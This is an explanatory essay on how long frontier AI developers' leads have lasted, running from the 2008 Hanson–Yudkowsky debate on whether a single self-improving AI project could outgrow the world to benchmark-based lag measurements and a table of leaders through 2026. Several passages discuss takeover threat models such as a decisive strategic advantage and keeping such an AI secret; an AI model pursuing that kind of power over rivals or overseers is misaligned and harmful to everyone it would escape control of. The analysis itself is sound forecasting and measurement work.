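# How long leads between AI developers have lasted since 2018

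## What the gradualists predicted in 2008

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company's lead is the length of time it stays ahead of every rival on a stated measure. The length of leads matters because a developer far ahead of the rest has time to slow down and check its work, but might also gain power that nobody else could resist. Before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, people were already arguing about how long such leads would last, and much of the later discussion goes back to an exchange of blog posts in late 2008.

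A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process a huge body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Because operations need chips and electricity, training compute is also a rough guide to cost, and a rival that knows exactly how a model works may still lack the means to build one as good.

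The frontier is the best capability that any publicly known model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers.

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. This difference affects leads because rivals of an open-weight developer can get its finished model on the day of release, though they may not get the data or methods behind it. Rivals of a closed developer have to find some other way to learn what it did.

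### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and some of their comments on each other's posts. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would at some point improve extremely fast (the "foom" of the title), and that this would probably happen inside a single project. Hanson doubted it would be that fast, though he thought the world economy might well shift to a much faster growth rate within a century, as it had with farming and industry, and he could imagine the AI industry as a whole growing very quickly. As he wound up his side, he wrote that the "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether one project's AI would outgrow the rest of the world or many projects would advance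 together, each drawing on the others' improvements.

### Hanson's case for many

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help build better tools. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until it is so productive that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

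The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at tasks that included improving computers. Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. He had the right idea years before almost anyone else and a skilled team to pursue it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. This is only one case, and Yudkowsky replied that the output of Engelbart's tools did not do enough to improve the next tools, whereas an AI's output might.

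Hanson divided any system into its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, a project working alone has to produce all of it. To get far ahead on architecture alone, it would need many deep insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. He thought this nowhere near enough, since he put the growth needed for a takeover at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky disputed that figure. He guessed that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it mastered molecular manufacturing, with more to follow. Twenty such insights would provide all the growth in that middle stage, so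 a good part of the disagreement is about how much an AI's power would have to grow.

In a 1999 essay that he reposted for the debate, Hanson complained that futurists too often imagine self-sufficient units, such as space colonies, desktop factories, or a lone research group that suddenly pulls ahead of the world. He granted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that groups that trade with others do too, and stay far ahead. He expected AI to follow the usual path of a new technology, which starts with many incompatible styles and settles on a few standards. Groups that share the standards can then exchange improvements, and a group that starts from scratch on its own rarely beats them.

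Leads could still be long under some conditions. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a market will outrun the others. The gap narrows when information leaks and when competitors share standards or depend on one another's inputs. It widens when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins help bring new ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. With more competitors, the winner finishes closer to the runner-up but further above the average. In his reading of history, our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly because information leaked much more by then. For AI, he pictured a large community of developers with paying customers, common standards and shared content, where he found it hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead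 of others".

Some of the views Hanson held alongside this forecast have little to do with the AI industry that later developed. He thought software copies of human brains might well arrive before other kinds of AI. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and he spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. His forecast about leads could therefore come true for reasons he did not give.

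### Yudkowsky's reply

Human researchers improve their tools but not their own brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code could become better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that such gains could accumulate inside one project faster than ideas could spread between projects, in which case even a day's head start might matter. He said the argument would be weaker if most of the research that a group benefits from came from outside the group, because a 50 per cent advantage for that group then "doesn't cascade much". He and Robin Hanson were therefore close to agreeing that the thing to look at was the share of a project's progress that comes from its own work rather than from others.

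Yudkowsky's second reply was that parts of one artificial mind may not fit another. Nobody in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge and plugged it into a new AI program. It was easier to start from standard examples and let the program learn everything afresh, and cheaper computing would make relearning easier still. In his example, two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept, and from then on their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same source code. The barrier is higher between different architectures, and it applies to improvements in the code as much as to knowledge. General insights would be easier to share, but only AIs that already understood AI theory could use them, and he thought the rapid phase would have begun by then.

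Hanson answered that visionaries at academic conferences naturally take incompatible approaches, but that commercial software developers try much harder to match standards. Both men were extrapolating, one from research prototypes and the other from the software business. Neither could yet observe a commercial race to build general AI.

This disagreement rested on different views of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insight. A larger role for insight also meant larger gaps between projects, since a team either has the crucial idea or does not. His case would hold even if takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders could see such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

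The two met again in June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the proposition that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control "a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. This is more precise than the 2008 question because it supplies a comparison, but it leaves "much" undefined, an issue raised by one reader who thought the proposition obviously true.

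### Christiano's version

By 2018 machine learning had moved much faster than brain emulation, and Hanson's scenario looked dated. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the "gradualist torch" had passed to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff").

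Christiano's reasoning relies less on economics than Hanson's does. At every stage, developers try to make AI as useful as they can, trading one quality off against another. The best available compromise tends to improve gradually, so before there is an AI that could overturn the world, a slightly worse one will already have changed it a great deal. Christiano disagreed with a number of Hanson's points about mess and many small parts, and thought they distracted from this argument. One reader objected that a new algorithm sometimes makes a hard problem suddenly easy. Christiano knew of no case where this had a large economic effect, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to the other side.

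In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano also proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year. The test measures total output rather than the distance between developers, so one company could stay in front throughout a slow takeoff, and output could jump while five companies were level. For leads, gradual progress implies only that a developer gets less far ahead by taking a step first, because no single step is very large.

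### Three claims in one

A post on Econlib, an economics site, summarized the gradualist view as the prediction that superintelligence would come in "a gradual and decentralized manner", with no dramatic first-mover advantage. Such statements combine three claims that can be true or false separately: that ideas leak from developer to developer, that rivals catch up quickly, and that no lead becomes decisive.

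The claim that knowledge leaks would look weaker if a developer relied on an important method for years while competent rivals, who could see what its models did and badly wanted to match them, neither learned the method nor worked it out themselves. Rediscovery makes the claim harder to test, because it closes a gap just as a leak does but shows that the idea was easy to find, not that secrets are hard to keep. A leaked idea also may not shorten anyone's lead if the rivals who hear of it cannot afford the chips.

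Hanson's phrase "vastly ahead" doesn't specify a number of months, so any threshold is a later reader's choice. A lead of several years on a broad measure of capability would count against the claim on almost any reading, and so would a lead that grew with each generation of models. A single company's long spell in first place need not count against it, because rivals may reach each of the company's levels a few months later while the company keeps advancing.

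A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. Short leads do not rule one out, since a few months might be enough if progress were fast enough. If a developer gained such an advantage, that would disprove the claim that no lead becomes decisive, but too late to be of much use to anyone else. A more useful warning would be a leader whose AI sped up the leader's research so much that the gap widened even though ideas kept leaking. The absence of a decisive lead so far is weak evidence for the claim, because Yudkowsky expected the rapid phase to start only around the time that an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it. But he did name outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers push an AI up to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without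 ever gaining insight into its own workings. In another, a diverse population of AIs trades knowledge and skills widely, and only the whole economy, never a single system, improves itself rapidly.

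## How a lead is measured in months

Testing Hanson's forecast requires a way to turn "ahead" into a number. The usual method needs only a score and a release date for each model. It starts from the follower and looks back to find how long ago the frontier first reached the level that the follower has now. This is the backward-looking lag, and at date t it is

lag(t) = t − T(S)

Here S is the follower's best score at date t, and T(S) is the first date on which the frontier scored S or more. The follower can be a model, a company or a country. When researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, they treat the best closed model at each date as the frontier.

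The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the lag between open-weight and closed models for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Neither model changed in the next 29 days, but the lag grew by a day every day because it is measured up to the current date.

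The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops at once. Its average over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a developer released a model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109 days.

The choice of day also affects comparisons between followers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. Ergo's lag was 111 days longer than Kimi's when each was measured on its own release day, but 84 days longer when both were measured on 3 December, because Kimi's lag had been growing for a month.

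### Looking forward, and counting in points

The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the level that the frontier has now. If F is the frontier's score at date t, and U(F) is the first date on which the follower reaches F, then

forward-looking lag(t) = U(F) − t

On 3 December 2026 the frontier score was 368 points, set by Claude Fable 5.2. The forward-looking lag was the time from that date until an open-weight model scored 368. Nobody could know that length of time on the day, so any current figure for a forward-looking lag is a forecast.

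The two lags can differ considerably. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to American and Chinese scores in July 2026 and got a backward-looking lag of about six months for the Chinese models. On those trend lines, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, in March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent band from just under 9 months to more than 14. The forward-looking lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did, or if the leader has just jumped above its own trend.

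The gap in index points is F − S, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December was 31 points. Unlike the backward-looking lag, it responds immediately when the leader speeds up. If a leader four months ahead suddenly doubles its rate of progress while the follower carries on as before, the gap in points widens from the start. The backward-looking lag stays at four months for the next four months, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before the change, and only then begins to grow. The backward-looking lag, which is the most commonly quoted measure, would therefore be slow to show that a leader's AI had begun to speed up its research.

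### How the ECI combines benchmarks

All of these measures need a scale for comparing models from different years, which a single benchmark rarely provides. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's first GPT model and the much better GPT-2 would both score zero. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. The paper sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score.

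The method adapts item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing. Examiners sometimes need to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both, their marks show which exam was harder, and the examiners can put everyone on one scale. In the ECI, models are the students and benchmarks are the exams. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

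score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model should score 88 per cent when its capability is two units above the difficulty, 98 per cent at four units and 99.8 per cent at six. A two-unit gain in capability therefore raises the expected score by 38 percentage points from the 50 per cent mark, but by less than 2 points from the 98 per cent mark.

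Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, predicts all the scores, and then adjusts these values to make the squared errors small, with a mild penalty on large values. The fit doesn't use release dates, and nobody weights the benchmarks by hand. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks for a more recent version of the index. Epoch AI only scores models with at least four results.

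The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every C and every D changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes none either. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that progress looks like a shallow straight line on the ECI but like a steep exponential when the vertical axis is the length of tasks that models can complete. The size of a gap in points therefore depends on the choice of scale. The backward-looking lag depends only on release dates and the order of the models' scores, so stretching the scale unevenly would not change it as long as the order stayed the same.

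A deeper assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A lag on the ECI is therefore a kind of average across skills. In July 2026, according to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing low-level code for AI chips but still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath.

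The choice of tests and weights can change a lag by months. Unlike the ECI, which is an item response estimate, the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the version in use in July 2026, against 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Progress Index that Raschka used is a separate product and, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, is also an item response estimate.

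### From points to months

These figures for Kimi K3 are ranges because the frontier moves in jumps. A follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. The formula for the backward-looking lag counts from the release of the higher-scoring model, which gives the shorter figure. Counting from the release of the lower-scoring model gives the longer one.

The range of possible lags for a single model is sometimes wide. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, scores 139.7 in an ECI table from Epoch AI, between OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. OpenAI released o1-mini 130 days before R1 and o1 34 days before. The formula therefore gives a lag of 34 days on the ECI, while Raschka, using the Progress Index, gives 130. Differences of a few weeks between published lags for the same model may mean little.

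Another way to estimate the length of a lead is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain. Ho and colleagues used this reasoning in 2025. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they concluded that the leading developers were probably a few months apart.

For open-weight models, the same division gives a longer lag than the four-month average that Epoch AI reported. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points in the first five months of 2026. It also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take 6.9 months, and even at 15 points a year they would take 6.4.

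Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the most recent day on which the leading model was not "significantly better". To judge significance, it repeatedly drew benchmark results at random from the full set, allowing repeats, and refitted the whole index. It treated an earlier leader as matched if the open-weight model beat it in as few as 5 per cent of the refits. Epoch says that requiring the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher would raise the average lag to six months. That is close to the result of the division, and the remaining difference is small enough to come from rounding and from treating a stepped frontier as a straight line.

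Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, had 151.6 points in Epoch's table. Three days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 159.4. By the main estimates alone, the frontier had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, so on 23 April the lag was 156 days. If Kimi counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag runs from the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro of 11 December, and falls to 133 days. If Kimi also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag runs from 5 February and falls to 77 days. Near-ties like these are plausible because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi runs from 148 to 159 points, although some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and cancels when Epoch compares two of them within the same refit.

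Epoch's rule is a reasonable way to find how far back one must go before the data can rule out a tie. But it always errs in the follower's favour and, oddly, tends to produce shorter lags when scores are noisier. Six months is the better figure to compare with Raschka's, which come from comparing plain scores.

### Timing each score level

It is also possible to do without an index. The threshold method takes one benchmark and marks off score levels on it, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level s, a clock starts when the first closed model reaches it and stops when the first open-weight model does:

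gap(s) = first open-weight date for s − first closed date for s

Researchers can repeat this over many benchmarks, then average the gaps or plot them over time. If the same two models were first at several levels of one benchmark, that pair counts only once. The method works only if the benchmark's operators tested all the important models, since an untested model might have reached a level earlier. Someone has to judge each case and throw out the doubtful ones.

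A gap can be filed under the date the leader reached a level or the date the follower matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is 130 days for any level where these were the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. Forward-looking dating files that gap under September, and backward-looking dating files it under January. Backward-looking dating is safer for judging recent trends, because open-weight models have not yet matched some levels that closed models reached recently, and those gaps can't be measured yet. Under forward-looking dating, the latest months would include only the gaps that closed quickly, so followers would seem to be catching up even if nothing had changed.

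The threshold method tends to give longer gaps than the lag at release. Suppose closed models reach 50 per cent on a test in January and 60 per cent in June, and no open-weight model reaches either level until one scores 60 per cent in November. The new model's lag at release is five months. The threshold method gives a gap of ten months for the 50 per cent level and five months for the 60 per cent level. Both methods are valid, but it would be a mistake to plot their results on one graph and read the difference as a trend.

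### Biases and their directions

Release dates are a poor record of when a developer first had a capability. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, 42 days before the launch. Followers also hold models internally before release, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the two delays. If the leader waits six weeks and the follower waits two, the true lag is four weeks longer than the measured one. The measurement also omits models that a developer never releases. Both effects make measured lags too short when leaders hold back more than followers do.

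Training towards public tests also makes a lead look smaller if followers do more of it than leaders. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks whose questions are not public, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public ones. Since the ECI draws on many public benchmarks, Epoch expects it to understate the gap. Tuning by closed developers has the opposite effect, so the net error again depends on the difference between two unknown amounts.

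Saturated tests also shorten measured lags. Once an old leader, a new leader and a follower all score near 100 per cent, the follower appears level with the newest model, so its lag on that test is almost zero. The ECI's curve allows for this in principle, but scores near the top carry little information. With a slope of 1, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent implies almost eighteen times as much added capability as a rise from 50 to 51, so one faulty question can greatly change the estimate. Harder questions help only up to a point. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are about equally difficult is precise over a narrow range, while one with more varied questions covers a wider range but has few questions at each level of difficulty.

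Luck, by contrast, probably makes measured lags too long. The first model to reach a level is often one that scored somewhat above its true ability, and a group with more models in the test has more chances of a lucky score. If five closed models and two open-weight ones were equally capable, and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 ECI points, the best closed score would on average be about 0.9 points above the best open-weight score. At 14 points a year, that would look like a lead of three weeks. Benchmark operators do usually test more closed models. Hosting can also lengthen the measured lag, because testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through an outside company, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score.

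Changes to an index can raise or lower models' scores. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports that the best models scored 50 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 73 on the previous version. Comparing a closed model's old score with an open-weight model's new one would therefore produce a large false gap. Even a minor update by Artificial Analysis (2026) in August raised scores slightly, because it made grading more reliable.

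ECI scores also change, because Epoch refits them all together when new results arrive. Between the two Epoch tables used here, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 points to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0, which widened the gap between them from about 8 points to almost 11. But Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score above Kimi's level in both tables, so the lag in days by main estimates did not change.

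## Leads among the top developers, from GPT-2 to 2026

Epoch's public index only scores models released since January 2023, so evidence about earlier leads comes from single cases. Three useful cases are OpenAI's text generators GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) and its image generator DALL-E 2 (2022). Each was ahead of what outsiders had seen when OpenAI announced it. Each lead can be measured by how long a rival took to build an equally good model, or by how long it took before people could download one.

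### Three cases from before 2023

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a replica of the same size. By September the chipmaker Nvidia had reported better scores on standard language tests with a model more than five times as large. OpenAI released the weights of its largest version in November. GPT-2's lead therefore lasted six or seven months, depending on whether it ended with the replica or with Nvidia's model.

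DALL-E 2's lead was shorter. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022, and Google announced Imagen 47 days later. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, followed on 22 August, 138 days after DALL-E 2. These gaps measure the lead only roughly, because no common index ranked the three models. Google's evidence that people preferred Imagen's pictures came from its own test.

GPT-3 stayed ahead much longer, and its lead is better documented. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, tracks GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory within Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first successful copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months by Cottier's count. He treats the two as equally good, although OPT-175B's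 accuracy was about 2 per cent worse on average over 14 benchmarks. Researchers had to apply for its weights, and on 15 November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no model that anyone could immediately download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

The seven-month figure makes the lead look short because it runs from when OpenAI published GPT-3 to when DeepMind finished Gopher. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3 came out. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, which would have made the gap a little over a year. Outsiders may have seen a rough match for GPT-3 before Gopher came out, since other developers were producing models of GPT-3's class from May 2021.

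Copying GPT-3 took two years. Cottier found that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of hiring people who could train such a large model. Secrecy explains little of the delay, because OpenAI had published the model's design and training settings. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for the final training run and $49 million (range $15 million to $130 million) including failed attempts and experiments. Two years later, with better chips and more free software, Meta needed about $6 million in all and a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

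Google and DeepMind already had the money, the engineers and the data, but Cottier thinks they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI published GPT-3. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, anyone else would have needed another six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. GPT-3 is therefore a mixed case for Robin Hanson's forecast. The idea spread as soon as OpenAI published it, and a rich rival needed months to use it, but outside researchers waited two years for a copy they could obtain.

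### GPT-4's year in front

In July 2026, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI calculated how long each record-setting model had stayed at the top of the ECI. The comparison starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. Seventeen models had taken first place since GPT-4, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

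Other companies were well behind GPT-4 for most of the year after its release. In the table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 points. The best model from any other company at the end of 2023 was Anthropic's Claude Instant, with 121.1, and the best from Google was Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 116.9. But OpenAI itself did not beat GPT-4 until it released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, almost 13 months after GPT-4's release.

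A model loses first place when any other model beats it, including one from the same company. How long it leads therefore depends on how often that company releases a better model, as well as on how quickly rivals catch up. GPT-5, for example, lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model.

If the record rose faster, individual models would also spend less time on top, even if the distance between companies stayed the same. The record's recent rise of 14 points a year began when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

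OpenAI's GPT-3.5 may also have led for about a year before GPT-4 did. An earlier index table from Epoch AI, which includes scores for some models from 2021 and 2022, lists GPT-3.5 at 118.6 points, dated 15 March 2022. No model scores higher until GPT-4, 364 days later. If those scores are right, OpenAI led without a break for 716 days. But the scores are very uncertain. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122 points, and the one for Google's PaLM, released three weeks later, runs from 99 to 119. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any model from before 2023 had a long lead.

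### Counting companies instead of models

Many of the changes of leader that Epoch found were from one OpenAI model to another, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which sounds like companies overtaking one another. The September table also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, though not quite the same ones as in July, and in eight of the 17 changes one OpenAI model replaced another. The table below counts consecutive leaders from the same company as one spell. The margin is the number of points by which the company's first model in that spell beat the previous leader.

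| Company | Record-setting models | First day in the lead | Days | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 | 2.0 |
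| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 2.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84, still leading on 1 September | 0.8 |

OpenAI led for 1,014 of the 1,267 days to 1 September 2026, or 80 per cent. Anthropic led for 208 days (16 per cent) and Google for 45 (4 per cent). If the count starts when GPT-4 lost first place, OpenAI's share is still 72 per cent. Neither Anthropic nor Google led for more than 84 days in a row. All three companies are American, and Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had reached the ECI frontier since 2023.

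After GPT-4, the median spell in the lead was 84 days for a developer and 49 days for a single model. OpenAI's spells after GPT-4 lasted 72, 194, 216 and 180 days, with no clear tendency to shrink. This could be easy to miss when looking only at how long individual models stayed on top.

The forward-looking lag is the number of days between a record score and the first matching score from a different company. It is a better measure of how far behind the others were than time in first place. By September 2026, other companies had matched sixteen of the records set after GPT-4. The median lag for these records was 90 days, and the range was 22 to 216. For example, Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.5 Pro's record after 47 days.

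Some waits were longer because a rival model narrowly missed the leader's score. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the first model from another company to beat it was Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days later. But Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had come within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, and in Epoch's July table the two models are level at 147.10. Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points after 56 days, and Anthropic needed another 70 days to pass it. If both near misses count as matches, the median wait falls to 78 days.

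OpenAI led most of the time, but rivals usually matched any particular level about three months later. A simple count of lead changes cannot show this pattern. It fits Hanson's forecast that no project would get "vastly ahead", although he might not have expected the same company to lead so often.

### How far the count can be trusted

The median margin in the 17 changes at the top was only 2.0 points, and four margins were below 1 point, including the one that ended GPT-4's year in the lead. Epoch AI treats any increase as a new lead, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. In the September table, the 90 per cent interval is 159.3 to 165.8 points for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a difference of 0.8 points between them could easily be due to error in the estimates.

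Only o1-mini and o1 took the lead with intervals entirely above the previous leader's. That test is too strict, because some of the uncertainty is common to the new leader and the previous one. A less strict test counts the days when the leading company's best model was more than two points ahead of every other company's. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

OpenAI was at least two points ahead on 817 days, Google on 23 and Anthropic on none. On the other 427 days, about a third of the total, no company had a lead that large. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, and 56 of OpenAI's days count only because GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 2.01 points. Still, excluding smaller leads removes a fifth of OpenAI's days in front and all of Anthropic's.

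First place has also changed when Epoch refitted the index, without any new release at the top. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and Epoch called it the current leader. By September, Claude Fable 5 was first again. If the July order of these two models is right and the other September scores stand, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 131 days by 1 September, longer than any model since GPT-4. OpenAI's total would rise to 1,098 days, or 87 per cent.

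Claude Fable 5 is also hard to score because its safeguards flag some test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a tester using Anthropic's API then gets a refusal, and can either mark the task as failed or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the older model took over on roughly 8 per cent of tasks. Two careful testers could therefore give Claude Fable 5 noticeably different scores, and whether it ever led the ECI depends on a fraction of a point.

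Release dates are a smaller source of uncertainty. Epoch's pages imply three different dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro: 25 March, 31 March and 9 April 2025. The table above uses 25 March, which matches the published figure of 98 days for o1's lead. If the date was 31 March, o1 led for 104 days and OpenAI led for 1,020 days in total. If it was 9 April, Google's first period in the lead lasted only a week.

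A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a release. Epoch AI gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 by the first date, and the model went on to score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3 counts from its announcement, Google's 22-day lead disappears, although the version OpenAI released in April may have differed from the one it announced.

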